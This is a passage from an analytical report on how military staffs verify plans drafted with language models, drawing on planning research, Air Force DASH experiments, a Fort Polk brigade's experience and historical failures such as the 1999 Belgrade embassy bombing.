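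Asking a model to check a plan does not reliably show whether the plan is valid. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked fairly small open models whether candidate answers to planning questions were valid, and the models were right only 50 per cent of the time. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity was right 66 per cent of the time, so the models contained some of the information needed for a correct answer that their answers did not reflect. Larger models may well do better, but they can fail too. In *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026) gave three models a map and an impossible mission. GPT-4o rated the mission feasible, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 gave no definite answer. A separate program that calculated where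 the vehicle could go rejected the mission.

### Putting a checker behind the model

Developers can keep the language model and add a separate program to check its plans. In this generate-and-check design, the model drafts a plan, the program checks it, and any failure goes back to the model for another attempt. *SokoBench* (2026) applies a widely used version, LLM-Modulo, to puzzles about pushing boxes around a warehouse. The loop ends with either a valid plan or, after three failed attempts, a message that the program could not find a satisfactory solution. A staff officer who received a similar message could plan the move by hand.

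Retrying helps with faults that the checker can detect. If a model gets 40 per cent of its drafts right and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one valid plan in three attempts is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent. Retrying does not reduce the share of accepted plans with faults that the checker cannot detect. Suppose 30 of every 100 drafts break a rule and, independently of that, one in ten relies on a bridge that no longer exists. The checker rejects the 30, but seven of the 70 it accepts still rely on the missing bridge, the same one in ten as before.

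In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report some of the largest gains from such a design. In their system, the language model translates an English description of the problem into PDDL and uses error logs from a validator to repair the translation. A conventional planner then writes the plan. GPT-5.4 on its own solved between 7 and 49 per cent of the problems in four sets from PlanBench, a standard planning test. With the full system, it solved 90 per cent of one set and all of the other three.

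The gains did not carry over to every model or every kind of problem. Gemini 3 Flash already solved at least 96 per cent of each PlanBench set without the system, so the system added almost nothing. The system also made little difference to GPT-5.4's results on fitting meetings into calendars or arranging trips around available flights. La Malfa and colleagues describe these as problems of satisfying many constraints at once. Much military scheduling, such as assigning cargo to ships, is similar. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, marked the answers against the correct ones, so the scores also depend on how accurately it marked them.

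The weakest part of such a system is the translation into PDDL. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to verify what language models do, the PDDL they write usually has correct syntax, but on one benchmark only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of it had the right meaning. If the model leaves a river out of its description, the planner will send the convoy straight across it and VAL will confirm that the plan is valid. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) reports better results with a different formal checker. When GPT-5 translated the plans, 95.89 per cent of the verdicts were right, compared with about 52 per cent for GPT-4o. But some of GPT-5's translations passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do.

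*SokoBench* avoided part of this problem by having people write and verify the rules beforehand, so that the model supplied only the details of each puzzle. A headquarters could do the same, since the rules for fuel and bridges change much less often than the positions of trucks. It would still have to check how the program matches the plan to the rules. When the wording of a step does not fit any known action, the verifier in *LexiCon* replaces it with the known action whose spelling is closest. Similar software could check a convoy's crossing at "Bridge 13" when the plan sends it over "Bridge 12".

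Choi and colleagues' filter tests whether a mission is possible before anyone plans a route. It divides the mission into parts, tests each one and identifies any that fail, so that the language model can explain the problem to the operator. They acknowledge that every part can pass even when the whole mission is impossible. For example, a convoy might be able to reach either the fuel point or the bridge by noon, but not both. They also assume that the operator, the model and the filter all have the same map, so a mistake on the map would affect all three.

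*Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) replaces formal rules with a second language model that criticises the first model's plan in ordinary language. This is easier to set up, and the second model may detect a problem that no rule covers, but its approval doesn't guarantee that the plan is sound. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) uses VAL's verdicts as a reward when training the planning model. This rewards the model for following the existing rules but gives it no feedback on anything those rules leave out.

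### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The most detailed public results on military problems come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments. The 2025 trial at Nellis mentioned in earlier sections was the third. A squadron from Nellis Air Force Base hosts the experiments at an unclassified site in Las Vegas, where companies and a team of military programmers build small tools and officers try them out.

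DASH deals with battle management, directing aircraft and other forces during a fight. These decisions take minutes, unlike those in a theatre plan. Most of the figures come from articles by Deb Henley, a public affairs writer for the Air Force, so they are the organisers' own account.

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports on the first experiment, held in April 2025. Crews decided what they could do about a target or another unit, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. They worked through one scenario without the new tools and then a similar one with them. With the tools, decisions took about a seventh of the time. The tools generated three times as many valid solutions and made errors at about the same rate as people. Since the crews used the tools second, practice may explain part of the improvement.

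DASH-2, in the summer of 2025, focused on choosing weapons for targets. Six companies and the military team had two weeks to build their tools. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, told reporters that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software produced about 400 times as many per minute.

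Some of the software's options would not have worked, and the errors were easy to miss. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, General Claude gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor for use in cloudy weather. In a validator, this would be a missing precondition, because the weapon needs a clear view of its target. A program can test for that if it has both the rule and a forecast. The general said two weeks had not been long enough to build in the "checks and balances".

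In the more favourable official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that the software was as accurate as people. This is consistent with what the general said, because people's options contain errors too. Henley adds that in one case a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. Many of that tool's errors therefore probably had the same cause, and checking for it would have caught most of them.

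Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70 per cent of 6,000 solutions are valid, 1,800 are not. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need 100 hours to check all 6,000. At that volume, people can check only a small sample or the few options the software ranks highest.

In September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel built complete courses of action in DASH-3. The tasks included planning an airstrike, finding new bases for aircraft and protecting a disabled Navy ship. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people took about 19 minutes to produce a course of action and the software took less than one. The figures quoted earlier are the shares of options that were viable and tactically valid, 97 per cent for the best tool and 48 per cent for people.

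The 97 per cent figure is for one company's tool, and the Air Force's account does not give the other tools' scores. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, described several other limitations of the experiment in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. The winning company had prepared this material for its tool, but the people had to absorb it quickly and then solve unfamiliar problems under deliberate pressure, using unclassified stand-ins for their usual data. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

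The experiment compared a well-prepared program with people doing unfamiliar work. A trained staff doing its usual work would probably have scored above 48 per cent, and the software might have scored below 97 per cent with raw data. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

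DASH-3 also provides little evidence about the weather errors in DASH-2. Henley explains that the simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. Ohlund said weather was not a primary focus, although SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* calls it a key focus. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, but the colonel warned that language models may not have learned military jargon and acronyms. The experiment with renamed block puzzles gives that concern some support.

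### How the Air Force scored the options

The published accounts do not define "viable" or identify who applied the word to each option. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025) invited companies to take part in DASH-3 and listed the planned measurements. The organisers planned to count the opportunities for a decision that each team recognised or missed, time the decisions, look for errors and ask operators how confident they were. They also planned to assess the software on speed, correctness, completeness and user experience. The notice left the details of the experiment to an attachment.

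The notice also refers throughout to decisions by a "human-machine team", but the 97 per cent applies to "machine-generated recommendations". It is unclear whether people corrected the options before the Air Force scored them, in which case the figure would partly reflect their work.

The scoring method affects how much the result means. Officers who knew which options came from a computer might have been too generous or too strict with them. A program that scored the options against fixed rules would have treated human and computer options alike, but it could have missed the same problems the tools missed. According to SIGNAL Media, the organisers told companies beforehand what outputs they expected. This is normal in software development, but a high score may partly reflect how well a company followed the specification.

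The score's reliability also depends on the number of options, which the accounts of DASH-3 do not give. If people produced 25 options and 12 were viable, the score would be 48 per cent, but their true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 30 and 67 per cent.

The Pentagon had already used a fairer method in 2024, when several combatant commands tested a generative AI tool for logistics plans during GIDE 9, one of a series of quarterly command-and-control experiments. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tested generative AI to draft supply plans* describes a single-blind test in which one team of staff officers used the tool, another worked in the traditional way, and the assessors did not know which team had produced which results. The article reports no scores, so the test is useful mainly as a model for later ones.

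Hiding a plan's source from its assessors prevents favouritism, but they may still not know whether roads and bridges are "still intact as of this morning". Breaking Defense lists this among the questions for a logistics staff.

Later experiments have not settled how good the options are. In May 2026, the Air Force combined tools for three decisions in an event it called MASH. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes the operators as "expert evaluators" who gave feedback to developers sitting behind them. That arrangement helps developers improve the software, but it is not a blind test. The Air Force Research Laboratory's lead for the event reported a remarkable increase in the quality of the options but gave no figure. In *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was still going on.

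In another DASH experiment that July, laboratory software assessed each trial as it happened and showed the results to the companies and operators. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no accuracy figure for that event either.

### Twenty choices at 97 per cent

Even if a score of 97 per cent were accurate, it would apply to one option at a time, and a plan for a whole operation combines many. If each of n choices is valid with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance that all of them are valid is pⁿ. For a plan with twenty choices at 97 per cent, this is 0.97²⁰, or about 54 per cent.

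| Choices in the plan | Each 97% valid | Each 99% valid | Each 99.9% valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 74% | 90% | 99% |
| 20 | 54% | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 22% | 61% | 95% |

A plan with twenty choices has a 95 per cent chance of being wholly valid only if each choice is valid about 99.7 per cent of the time.

MASH, for example, linked three decisions. One tool recommended what to do about a target, a second ranked the weapons or other means of doing it, and a third added the supporting forces. Different companies built the tools, and each tool's output went to the next. If each tool were right 97 per cent of the time, the whole chain would be right 91 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent each, that would fall to 73 per cent.

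The simple multiplication underestimates the share of entirely valid plans if errors tend to occur together. A tool that lacks a rule about clouds, for example, may choose badly for several targets on a cloudy day and for none on a clear one, which concentrates the errors in fewer plans. In the extreme case, 97 per cent of plans would be entirely valid and the other 3 per cent wrong throughout. The share for real plans of twenty choices probably lies between 54 and 97 per cent.

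The multiplication also applies only if nobody corrects errors. People scored 48 per cent in DASH-3. At that rate, fewer than one in two million plans with twenty choices would be wholly valid. Staffs clearly do better than that because they find and fix errors as they work.

A checker has the same effect. If it finds 80 per cent of the invalid choices and someone corrects them, the share of invalid choices falls from 3 per cent to 0.6 per cent, and the chance of a wholly valid plan rises from 54 to 89 per cent. But if a third of the errors are kinds the checker cannot detect, the chance rises only to about 75 per cent. People have to find the remaining errors, as a brigade staff did in a case described in the next section.

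Operators can catch the software's errors more easily in some tasks than in others. Major General Luke Cropsey, who manages the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* for starting with narrow uses, in which operators still have a good sense of what the answer should look like. An experienced logistics officer may notice that a convoy's fuel figure is too low, but would have much more trouble finding one unsuitable weapon among 6,000 proposed solutions.

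## How a staff checks a plan

Military staffs checked plans for mistakes long before they had language models, and doctrine still requires most of those checks. The checks developed in headquarters where each section kept its own charts and files, so staff could find errors by comparing one section's figures with another's. When a single program supplies every section's figures, some checks still work, but others only compare the program's output with itself.

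### The five tests of a course of action

Joint doctrine gives five criteria for a valid course of action. The staff should repair or drop any option that fails one of them.

- **Adequate:** it can accomplish the mission within the commander's guidance.
- **Feasible:** the force can carry it out with the time, space and resources it has.
- **Acceptable:** the likely gain justifies the cost and risk.
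- **Distinguishable:** it differs significantly from the other options.
- **Complete:** it states who will do what, where, when, how and why.

Some of these criteria do little to expose errors of fact. The brigade's faulty fuel plan would count as complete, because its supply table had a figure in every box. A language model can easily meet this criterion. It can also write ten options that look distinguishable but all depend on the same bridge. The feasibility check should expose the fuel shortage, but only if the officer doing it calculates the fuel needed from figures that did not come from the plan.

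Theatre plans also go to reviewers outside the headquarters. A Department of Defense instruction calls this review the department's primary way of overseeing whether planners follow its guidance. The reviewers draw on advice about feasibility and risk from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the regional commanders and the heads of the services. If all their staffs test the plan with the same transport figures, the extra reviews involve more senior people without adding new data.

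*Trust but Verify* (Perry, 2026), an Air Force officer's study of when commanders can rely on language models, lists possible uses for them in nearly every phase of joint planning: summarising guidance, generating options, simulating the enemy in the wargame, helping to build the table that scores the options and drafting the annexes. Perry suggests evaluating the models as one would junior lieutenants. A headquarters that used one model for all these tasks would have that model help test and score its own options.

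### Checks on facts, targets and law

Running estimates can reveal that the facts behind a plan have changed. If the logistics officer's estimate shows 60,000 litres of fuel on hand and the plan assumes 80,000, somebody has to explain the difference. This check works when the officer gets the figure from the battalions' reports. If the planning software fills in the estimate from the database it used to write the plan, the two figures will always agree, even if the database is wrong.

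The staff needs to update its estimates constantly because plans go out of date. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, a paper of lessons on planning in large-scale combat, describes a plan as an interim product based on what the staff knew at one moment. It compares a division's daily update briefing to a short mission analysis. A briefing assembled by software can serve the same purpose, provided it includes new reports from the field.

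For a large deployment, the units and headquarters involved must validate the movement data. Under joint doctrine, this means confirming that the records contain no errors that would stop the computers from processing them, and that they match the real status and availability of the units. Software can do almost all of the first check. For the second, someone in the unit has to count the vehicles or weigh the cargo. A green tick on the screen may cover only the first check, but a planner could easily think it covers both.

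Intelligence analysts first vet each target by assessing whether the intelligence behind it is accurate. Operations staff then validate the target. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), this means making sure that the target fits the commander's guidance, complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement, and is not on a restricted list. Validation compares the target only with documents, so a building that is wrongly described in its file can still pass.

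The manual also requires the staff to check during the operation whether planned targets still serve the commander's objectives and whether their recorded locations are accurate. The staff must also make a positive identification by observing and analysing the target's characteristics, so a new drone image can contradict an old file. But according to the manual, the steps for planned targets "simply confirm, verify, and validate previous decisions", and a hurried staff could satisfy that wording by rereading the same file.

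The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016), which sets standards for building target files, defines a timeframe for "expedited" vetting, so the rules already allow a faster first check. The same standards warn in bold type that failures of due diligence can have strategic consequences for the United States and its allies (Aftergood, 2016, *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*).

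A military lawyer reviews the plan and its targets against the law. The lawyer may find that a lawful target needs a smaller weapon, or that an attack would cause too much civilian harm for the advantage it offers. But the lawyer normally takes the facts from the file. If a language model has summarised that file and left out a report of civilians nearby, the lawyer may reason correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. The review is more independent when the lawyer opens the original reports and checks their dates.

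The last checks involve the units that will carry out the plan. In a confirmation brief, battalion commanders repeat the order in their own words soon after receiving it. In a backbrief, they explain how they intend to carry it out. At a rehearsal, they often walk across a large model of the ground and describe what their units will be doing at each stage. A tank commander who knows how much fuel the vehicles use off-road may well point out that the plan is two tanker trucks short.

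These briefings can reveal errors that are in both the brigade's software and its database, because the battalions have their own knowledge of their vehicles and sometimes of the ground. That advantage shrinks if the battalion staffs give the order to the same language model and read out its summary. Rehearsals also come late, after the battalions have spent much of their preparation time on the plan.

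### A wargame with a computer as referee

In Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making*, an instructor and two students at the US Army Command and General Staff College describe using a language model to decide the result of each clash in a wargame. They chose a model comparable to GPT-4.1, told it to act as an impartial referee, and gave it army manuals, the operation order and handbooks on the capabilities of both sides.

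For the first course of action, the staff described every friendly action in detail. The results consistently favoured the friendly side, and people often had to correct them. For the second, the staff ran two copies of the referee in parallel. One received the same kind of detailed description, and the other received only the main effort and key tasks. The staff judged the results from the less detailed description far more realistic.

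The wording of a request can therefore bias the result of a wargame. Planners who describe a plan they favor in great detail may unintentionally get a better verdict than it deserves. The experimenters think that too much detail kept the model from accounting for other factors. Another possible cause is that the detailed request covered friendly actions much more fully than the enemy's. The trial was too small to distinguish between the two explanations.

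In the third turn, a friendly battalion of three companies attacked an enemy force of more than five companies to hold it in place. The model put the friendly side at 75 per cent of its strength afterwards and the enemy at 40 per cent. The staff thought this was much too optimistic. According to the model's explanation, the result depended on artillery, attack helicopters and close air support, all fully available. The human planners had assumed, without noticing, that this support would have only a marginal effect.

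The staff then ran the turn again with weaker support.

| Artillery | Close air support | Friendly strength left |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Effective | Marginal | 70% |
| Marginal | Effective | 65% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

These runs show that the model responded sensibly to changes in the support, and the exercise exposed an assumption the staff had missed. Small Wars Journal also presents them as proof that the model's first answer was sound, but all four results rest on the same tables of weapon effects. If the tables exaggerate what artillery does to troops in prepared positions, every figure in the last column is too high, and rerunning the turn will not reveal the error.

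Staffs have some reason to distrust such tables. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, cites the naval writer Wayne Hughes, who found that forces consistently overestimate their weapons before using them in war. The article also quotes a 1988 US Congress publication on a well-known mathematical model of combat. That publication said no such model could predict a real conflict, partly because nobody can quantify leadership, morale and tactical skill.

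A headquarters could test a computer referee on battles whose results it already knows. Gallitelli mentions a database of 752 battles fought between 1904 and 1991, which could supply the cases. The testers would have to disguise the names and places, because a language model's training data probably includes accounts of the famous battles, and the model could repeat the recorded winner instead of working out the result.

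The question is becoming more urgent at the staff college. Defense.info's *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* (2026) reports that AI in a November 2025 wargame there increased the amount of work done and helped novice planners apply doctrine more deeply. It also includes a call to make AI wargames the default in all the college's planning exercises from the 2026–2027 academic year. The people who objected to the 75 per cent result had a sense of the losses such an attack usually involves. Officers who have only wargamed with a computer referee may not develop that sense.

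### Three orders at Fort Polk

The fullest account of a staff checking a language model's work comes from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, published the account in 2026, by three captains who had served on the brigade's staff. During an exercise at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, the brigade produced three complete brigade orders in roughly 23 hours each, which kept to the rule that subordinate units get two thirds of the available time.

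When an order arrived from the division, the staff gave it to an AI tool that picked out tasks, limits and deadlines. The brigade sent its battalions a warning order within an hour. A second tool organised the material for mission analysis, and officers then reviewed the tasks, assumptions and risks.

The plans officer worked out courses of action at the map with the commander and the operations officer, and the staff did not ask the software for any. In the twelfth hour of one planning cycle, the plans officer put on a headset and talked through the operation for twenty minutes while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. One tool transcribed the conversation, and thirty minutes later a language model had turned the transcript into a first draft of the order. Software also drafted timelines and the tables that coordinate the units' actions.

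The executive officer also used a model to generate awkward questions for the staff, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. Such questions may reveal gaps in the plan, though the staff still has to find the answers. This is a fairly safe way to use a language model for checking, since a bad question wastes only a minute.

Some of the drafts named the wrong units. Others inverted phase lines, the lines on a map that commanders use to control an advance, or invented control measures, such as boundaries and checkpoints, that were not in the original order. Some travel times were wrong by 30 to 60 minutes, enough to put a column moving at 25 kilometres an hour up to 25 kilometres from its planned position. The captains warn that any of these errors could have led troops to fire on their own side or miss a meeting with another unit.

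The brigade's section chiefs, the officers in charge of intelligence, fires and the other staff sections, caught the errors because they did not assume the software's output had been checked. They also knew what the draft was supposed to say, because people had created the plan and the model had only written it up. If the model had also created the plan, the staff would have had no earlier human version to compare its phase lines with.

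A staff can find all four kinds of error by comparing the draft with a source outside it. The division's order contains the real control measures, and the staff needs only a map and a speed table to recalculate a march. Like the machine validators in the previous section, a simple program could do some of this checking by flagging any name in the draft that is missing from the division's list. The section chiefs would then have more time to look for errors that can't be found by checking a list.

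The captains recommend that any brigade adopting such tools keep a single source of truth (one agreed place for current data), control the versions of its documents, and have named validators for each class of product. A named validator is a specific person whom the headquarters records as having checked a product before the commander approves it. For example, the movement officer might check march tables, and the fire support officer might check the artillery annex.

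A single source of truth prevents two sections from planning with different versions of the same road table. But an error in that table reaches every section, so the named validator still needs to check the table independently at least some of the time.

The captains go further and write that a brigade without these arrangements would do better not to adopt AI at all. Their rotation can't establish that, because they had no second brigade for comparison. They also took part in the work they describe, they give no count of the errors, and they couldn't report errors that nobody caught. Their account is good evidence that these kinds of mistakes happen and that attentive officers can find them, but it doesn't show what share of the mistakes the officers found.

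A brigade could estimate that share by having two officers check the same order separately. Suppose the first finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, and 8 errors appear on both lists. The second officer has found 8 of the first officer's 12, or two thirds. If that officer finds two thirds of all errors, the 10 on the second list imply a total of 15. In general,

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each officer found, m is the number on both lists, and N is the estimated total. Together the officers have found 14, so about one error remains. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. It leaves out errors in data that both officers relied on.

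Conditions at Fort Polk were also easier than in war. The network was unclassified and always connected, and nobody was trying to jam it. The captains advise staffs to practise planning without the tools in case the connection fails. This would also help them check plans, because an officer who can still build a march table by hand can recalculate one that looks odd.

### Officers outside their own field

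The section chiefs at Fort Polk were checking work in their own specialties, whereas students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College used a language model most when they were working outside theirs. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes five planning exercises in the 2024–2025 academic year, four of which gave a small number of students access to the model. The college learned about its use from surveys of the students and from usage figures that the vendor could see.

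The students used the tool most in mission analysis and less in the later steps. An Army artillery officer reported being much keener to use it when playing a supply or information planner than when planning artillery. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own fields and felt little need for the tool. Those who consulted it often thought they learned nothing new from its answers.

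The artillery officer had a sensible reason for this. Language models tend to do better on basic questions than on specialist ones, so a novice gains more from their answers than an expert does. But an artillery officer who asks about supply is less likely than a supply officer to notice a wrong answer. A real staff faces this problem when a post is vacant or when someone fills in for a specialist who is asleep.

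The usage figures have other possible explanations. The last exercise differed from the earlier ones in size as well as in who did which job, and some students may have lost interest by then. Chapa and Cantu report that many students struggled to get useful answers, became frustrated, and often asked others in their group instead. The students who kept using the tool in later steps reported better answers, but they were a self-selected minority. The article gives no error counts, so it cannot show how many wrong answers got into the plans.

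A headquarters can have one person use the tool and another check its answer. If an infantry officer drafts the supply annex with a language model, a logistics officer should validate it, even if the logistics officer works in another headquarters and has to do it by telephone.

Chapa and Cantu recommend requiring planning teams to compare their analysis with the model's at set points. A team can use the model's list of risks as a second opinion if it has already written its own, but a team that sees the model's list first will probably build on it, and agreement between the two lists will then mean much less.

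### How many hours the checking takes

Software has shortened the drafting of a plan far more than the checking. The number of people a full review needs is

P = N × t / h,

where N is the number of items, t the time to check one, and h the hours each person can work before the deadline. Suppose a plan contains 1,000 items, such as targets, loads and march times, and each takes 30 minutes to compare with its source. That makes 500 hours of work, or about 21 people working for a full day without sleep. On twelve-hour shifts it takes 42. A brigade does not have 42 spare specialists.

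A staff can save time by checking a random sample. If 30 of the 1,000 items are wrong, a careful check of 100 has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that a batch is unreliable, but it will probably miss a particular error, because a single mistaken target has only a one in ten chance of being in the sample. Even if all 100 items are correct, up to about 3 per cent of the full list could plausibly still be wrong.

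In a review by risk, the staff spends the most time per item on those that could do the most harm. It might put 50 of the 1,000 items in the highest-risk group and have two people check each one against different sources, which would take 50 hours. One person would check each of the next 150 items, which would take another 75 hours. Software would test the remaining 800 against simple rules, and people would check a random 50 of them in 25 hours.

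The table below compares the three methods. It assumes that 3 per cent of the items in every group are wrong and that each person catches 80 per cent of the errors in the items they check. It counts errors as caught only if a person, rather than the software, finds them.

| Method | Hours | People on 12-hour shifts | Errors left in the 50 riskiest items | Errors left in all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
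| Check everything once | 500 | 42 | 0.3 | 6 |
| Check a random 100 | 50 | 5 | 1.4 | 28 |
| Check by risk | 150 | 13 | 0.06 | 24 |

Review by risk leaves four times as many errors in the plan as a full review, but only a fifth as many among the items that matter most. For a staff of ordinary size, it is usually the best of the three methods. But it depends on putting items in the right group. If software assigns the groups from its own records, an error in an item's record can also move that item into the group that nobody examines. It is safer to group items by type, so that every target and every bridge counts as high risk whatever is in its record.

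That rule allows no shortcut when all 1,000 items are targets. Ten qualified people on twelve-hour shifts can check 240 a day at 30 minutes each. A commander who wants to strike more has to find more people, wait, or knowingly attack targets that nobody has checked. Software can help by putting the file, the latest image and the restricted lists side by side. If that cuts the check to ten minutes, the same ten people can check 720 a day. The gain is real as long as they still look at the evidence and the software doesn't leave out an image that contradicts the file.

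### A procedure for one brigade

To combine these checks, a brigade's executive officer could reserve part of the planning time for checking before drafting begins, and name a validator and a deputy for each product. With 24 hours to plan, the brigade might reserve the last six. Ten validators could then make 120 half-hour checks, so the staff would know from the start how many high-risk items it has time to check.

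The executive officer then freezes a numbered version of the plan. Each validator works out the answer from the source before looking at the plan's figure.

| What the staff checks | Against which source | Who checks it | What stops the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and deadlines from the division | The division's full order, not a summary | Operations officer | A task that no unit has |
| Unit names, phase lines and control measures | The division's map overlay and current list of units | A plans officer who did not prepare the draft | A name or line that does not match |
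| March times | Distances on the map and speeds the battalions have recorded | Movement officer | A difference of more than 10 minutes |
| Fuel | Battalion stock reports and consumption rates for each kind of ground | Logistics officer | A need greater than the trucks can carry |
| Bridges | An engineer's or patrol's report less than 12 hours old | Engineer officer | No report, or a limit below the heaviest vehicle |
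| What each target is | A recent observation, separate from the target file | Intelligence officer | A conflict with the file, or no recent observation |
| Whether the brigade may attack it | The commander's guidance, the law, the rules of engagement and the restricted lists | Operations officer and military lawyer | An objection from either |
| The whole plan | The battalions' own plans, at the rehearsal | Executive officer | A battalion that cannot do its task in time |

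The limits of 10 minutes and 12 hours are examples, and a brigade would set its own. Official policy already assigns some of these duties, particularly for targets, and a unit's procedure has to be consistent with that policy.

For each check, the validator records the source, the time and the version of the plan. If someone later changes an item, the validation no longer holds for that item or anything that depends on it. For example, moving a refuelling point means rechecking the fuel table and the march times but not the target list.

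An unfinished check stops the plan, just as a failed one does. The commander can still go ahead, since waiting may be more dangerous than relying on a doubtful fuel figure, but has to sign a list of the unchecked items. The battalions receive the same list, so they know which figures to doubt.

In the brigade's fuel plan, a logistics officer who calculated fuel use from the route and the rates for each kind of ground would find the shortage. The staff would then hold the plan until they found two more trucks or chose the march along the main road. If the officer copied the rate from the planning software, the plan would pass the check despite the shortage, but the record would show where the rate came from.

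## Three earlier failures: 1990, 1999 and 2003

American headquarters had trouble checking plans and targets long before they had language models. In 1990 planners lacked the data for a huge deployment. In 1999 every database they consulted listed an embassy at its old address. In 2003 missile crews trusted software that mistook friendly aircraft for incoming missiles.

### 1990: a deployment without its data

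Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, was still drafting its plan for a war in the region when Army generals met on 1 August 1990 to review their part of it. Iraq invaded Kuwait less than 24 hours later, and the American deployment began on 7 August. Matthews and Holt's *So Many, So Much, So Far, So Fast* recounts the deployment from Transportation Command's side.

The Joint Operation Planning and Execution System, or JOPES, should have organised the movement. It is a set of procedures and programs for planning and then managing a deployment, and it works from the time-phased force and deployment data, the table with a row for every unit or load. When the table is complete, planners can add up what is due to leave each airfield on each day and compare the total with the aircraft available.

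In August 1990 neither the system nor the table was ready, so planners worked out much of the early airlift by hand. The arrangement had depended on somebody finishing the table before anyone needed it, which was not a safe assumption because the enemy could act first.

Planners working by hand ask each unit what it has to move, estimate how many aircraft that will fill, and then find the aircraft. The estimate is the weak point. If a unit has 300 light trucks of 3 tonnes each and an aircraft can lift 30 tonnes, a planner going by weight alone puts ten trucks on each flight and books 30 flights. But the cargo floor has room for only six trucks, so the unit needs 50 flights. A program can catch this mistake if it has a complete table, which gives the size of the trucks as well as their weight.

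Units could not check the movement records against what they actually had, because the records didn't exist. But the planners at least knew what they lacked, since an empty table is hard to mistake for a checked one. They could work around the gap, though probably with some delay and wasted aircraft space.

Better software would not have solved every problem. VII Corps, a large Army force that joined the deployment later, also had no contingency plan for the move. Hamilton writes in *The VII Corps Deployment to Saudi Arabia* that the corps at first discounted the importance of planning its transport. When the movement faltered, the commander of the US Army in Europe made his own staff responsible for planning and managing it.

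House subcommittee staff discussed the movement with government auditors in October 1990. GAO's *Desert Shield/Storm* (1992) reviewed how effectively Transportation Command had carried people and equipment. *Army Experiences with Deployment Planning in Operation Desert Shield* (Stucker and Kameny, 1993), written for the Army and the Secretary of Defense's office, studied the Army's side of the planning.

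In 1992 the Secretary of Defense put Transportation Command in charge of military transport in peacetime as well as in war. The armed forces also adopted the goal of tracking every load from origin to destination.

### 1999: an address in New Belgrade

In the spring of 1999, NATO was bombing Yugoslavia to stop its assault on Kosovo. The CIA proposed bombing the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which helped to equip the Yugoslav military, but it mistook the Chinese embassy for that building. On the night of 7 May, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the embassy, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring about 20 members of the embassy's staff.

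The CIA had the directorate's correct street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but a guided bomb needs coordinates. In *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999), the American diplomat Thomas Pickering explained to the Chinese government how an intelligence officer in Washington converted the address into coordinates.

The officer had two local commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and an American government map from 1997. None of them showed the directorate, but they did show two hotels and the headquarters of the Serbian Socialist Party, all about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti. The officer knew the street addresses of all three buildings. The officer drew parallel lines from them to the boulevard and assumed that the point where each line met it had the same house number as the building where the line started.

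This method works only if parallel streets use the same sequence of numbers, with odd and even numbers on the same sides. Some of these assumptions were wrong in New Belgrade, and the method led to the embassy, about 300 metres from the real directorate.

Soldiers use such techniques to find their approximate position. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told a House committee in July that nobody should use them to aim bombs. In the same testimony, the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), he said the agency normally advised on which kinds of target mattered and commented on targets that others had chosen. It had never before assembled and proposed a complete target by itself, and it had no written procedure for doing so.

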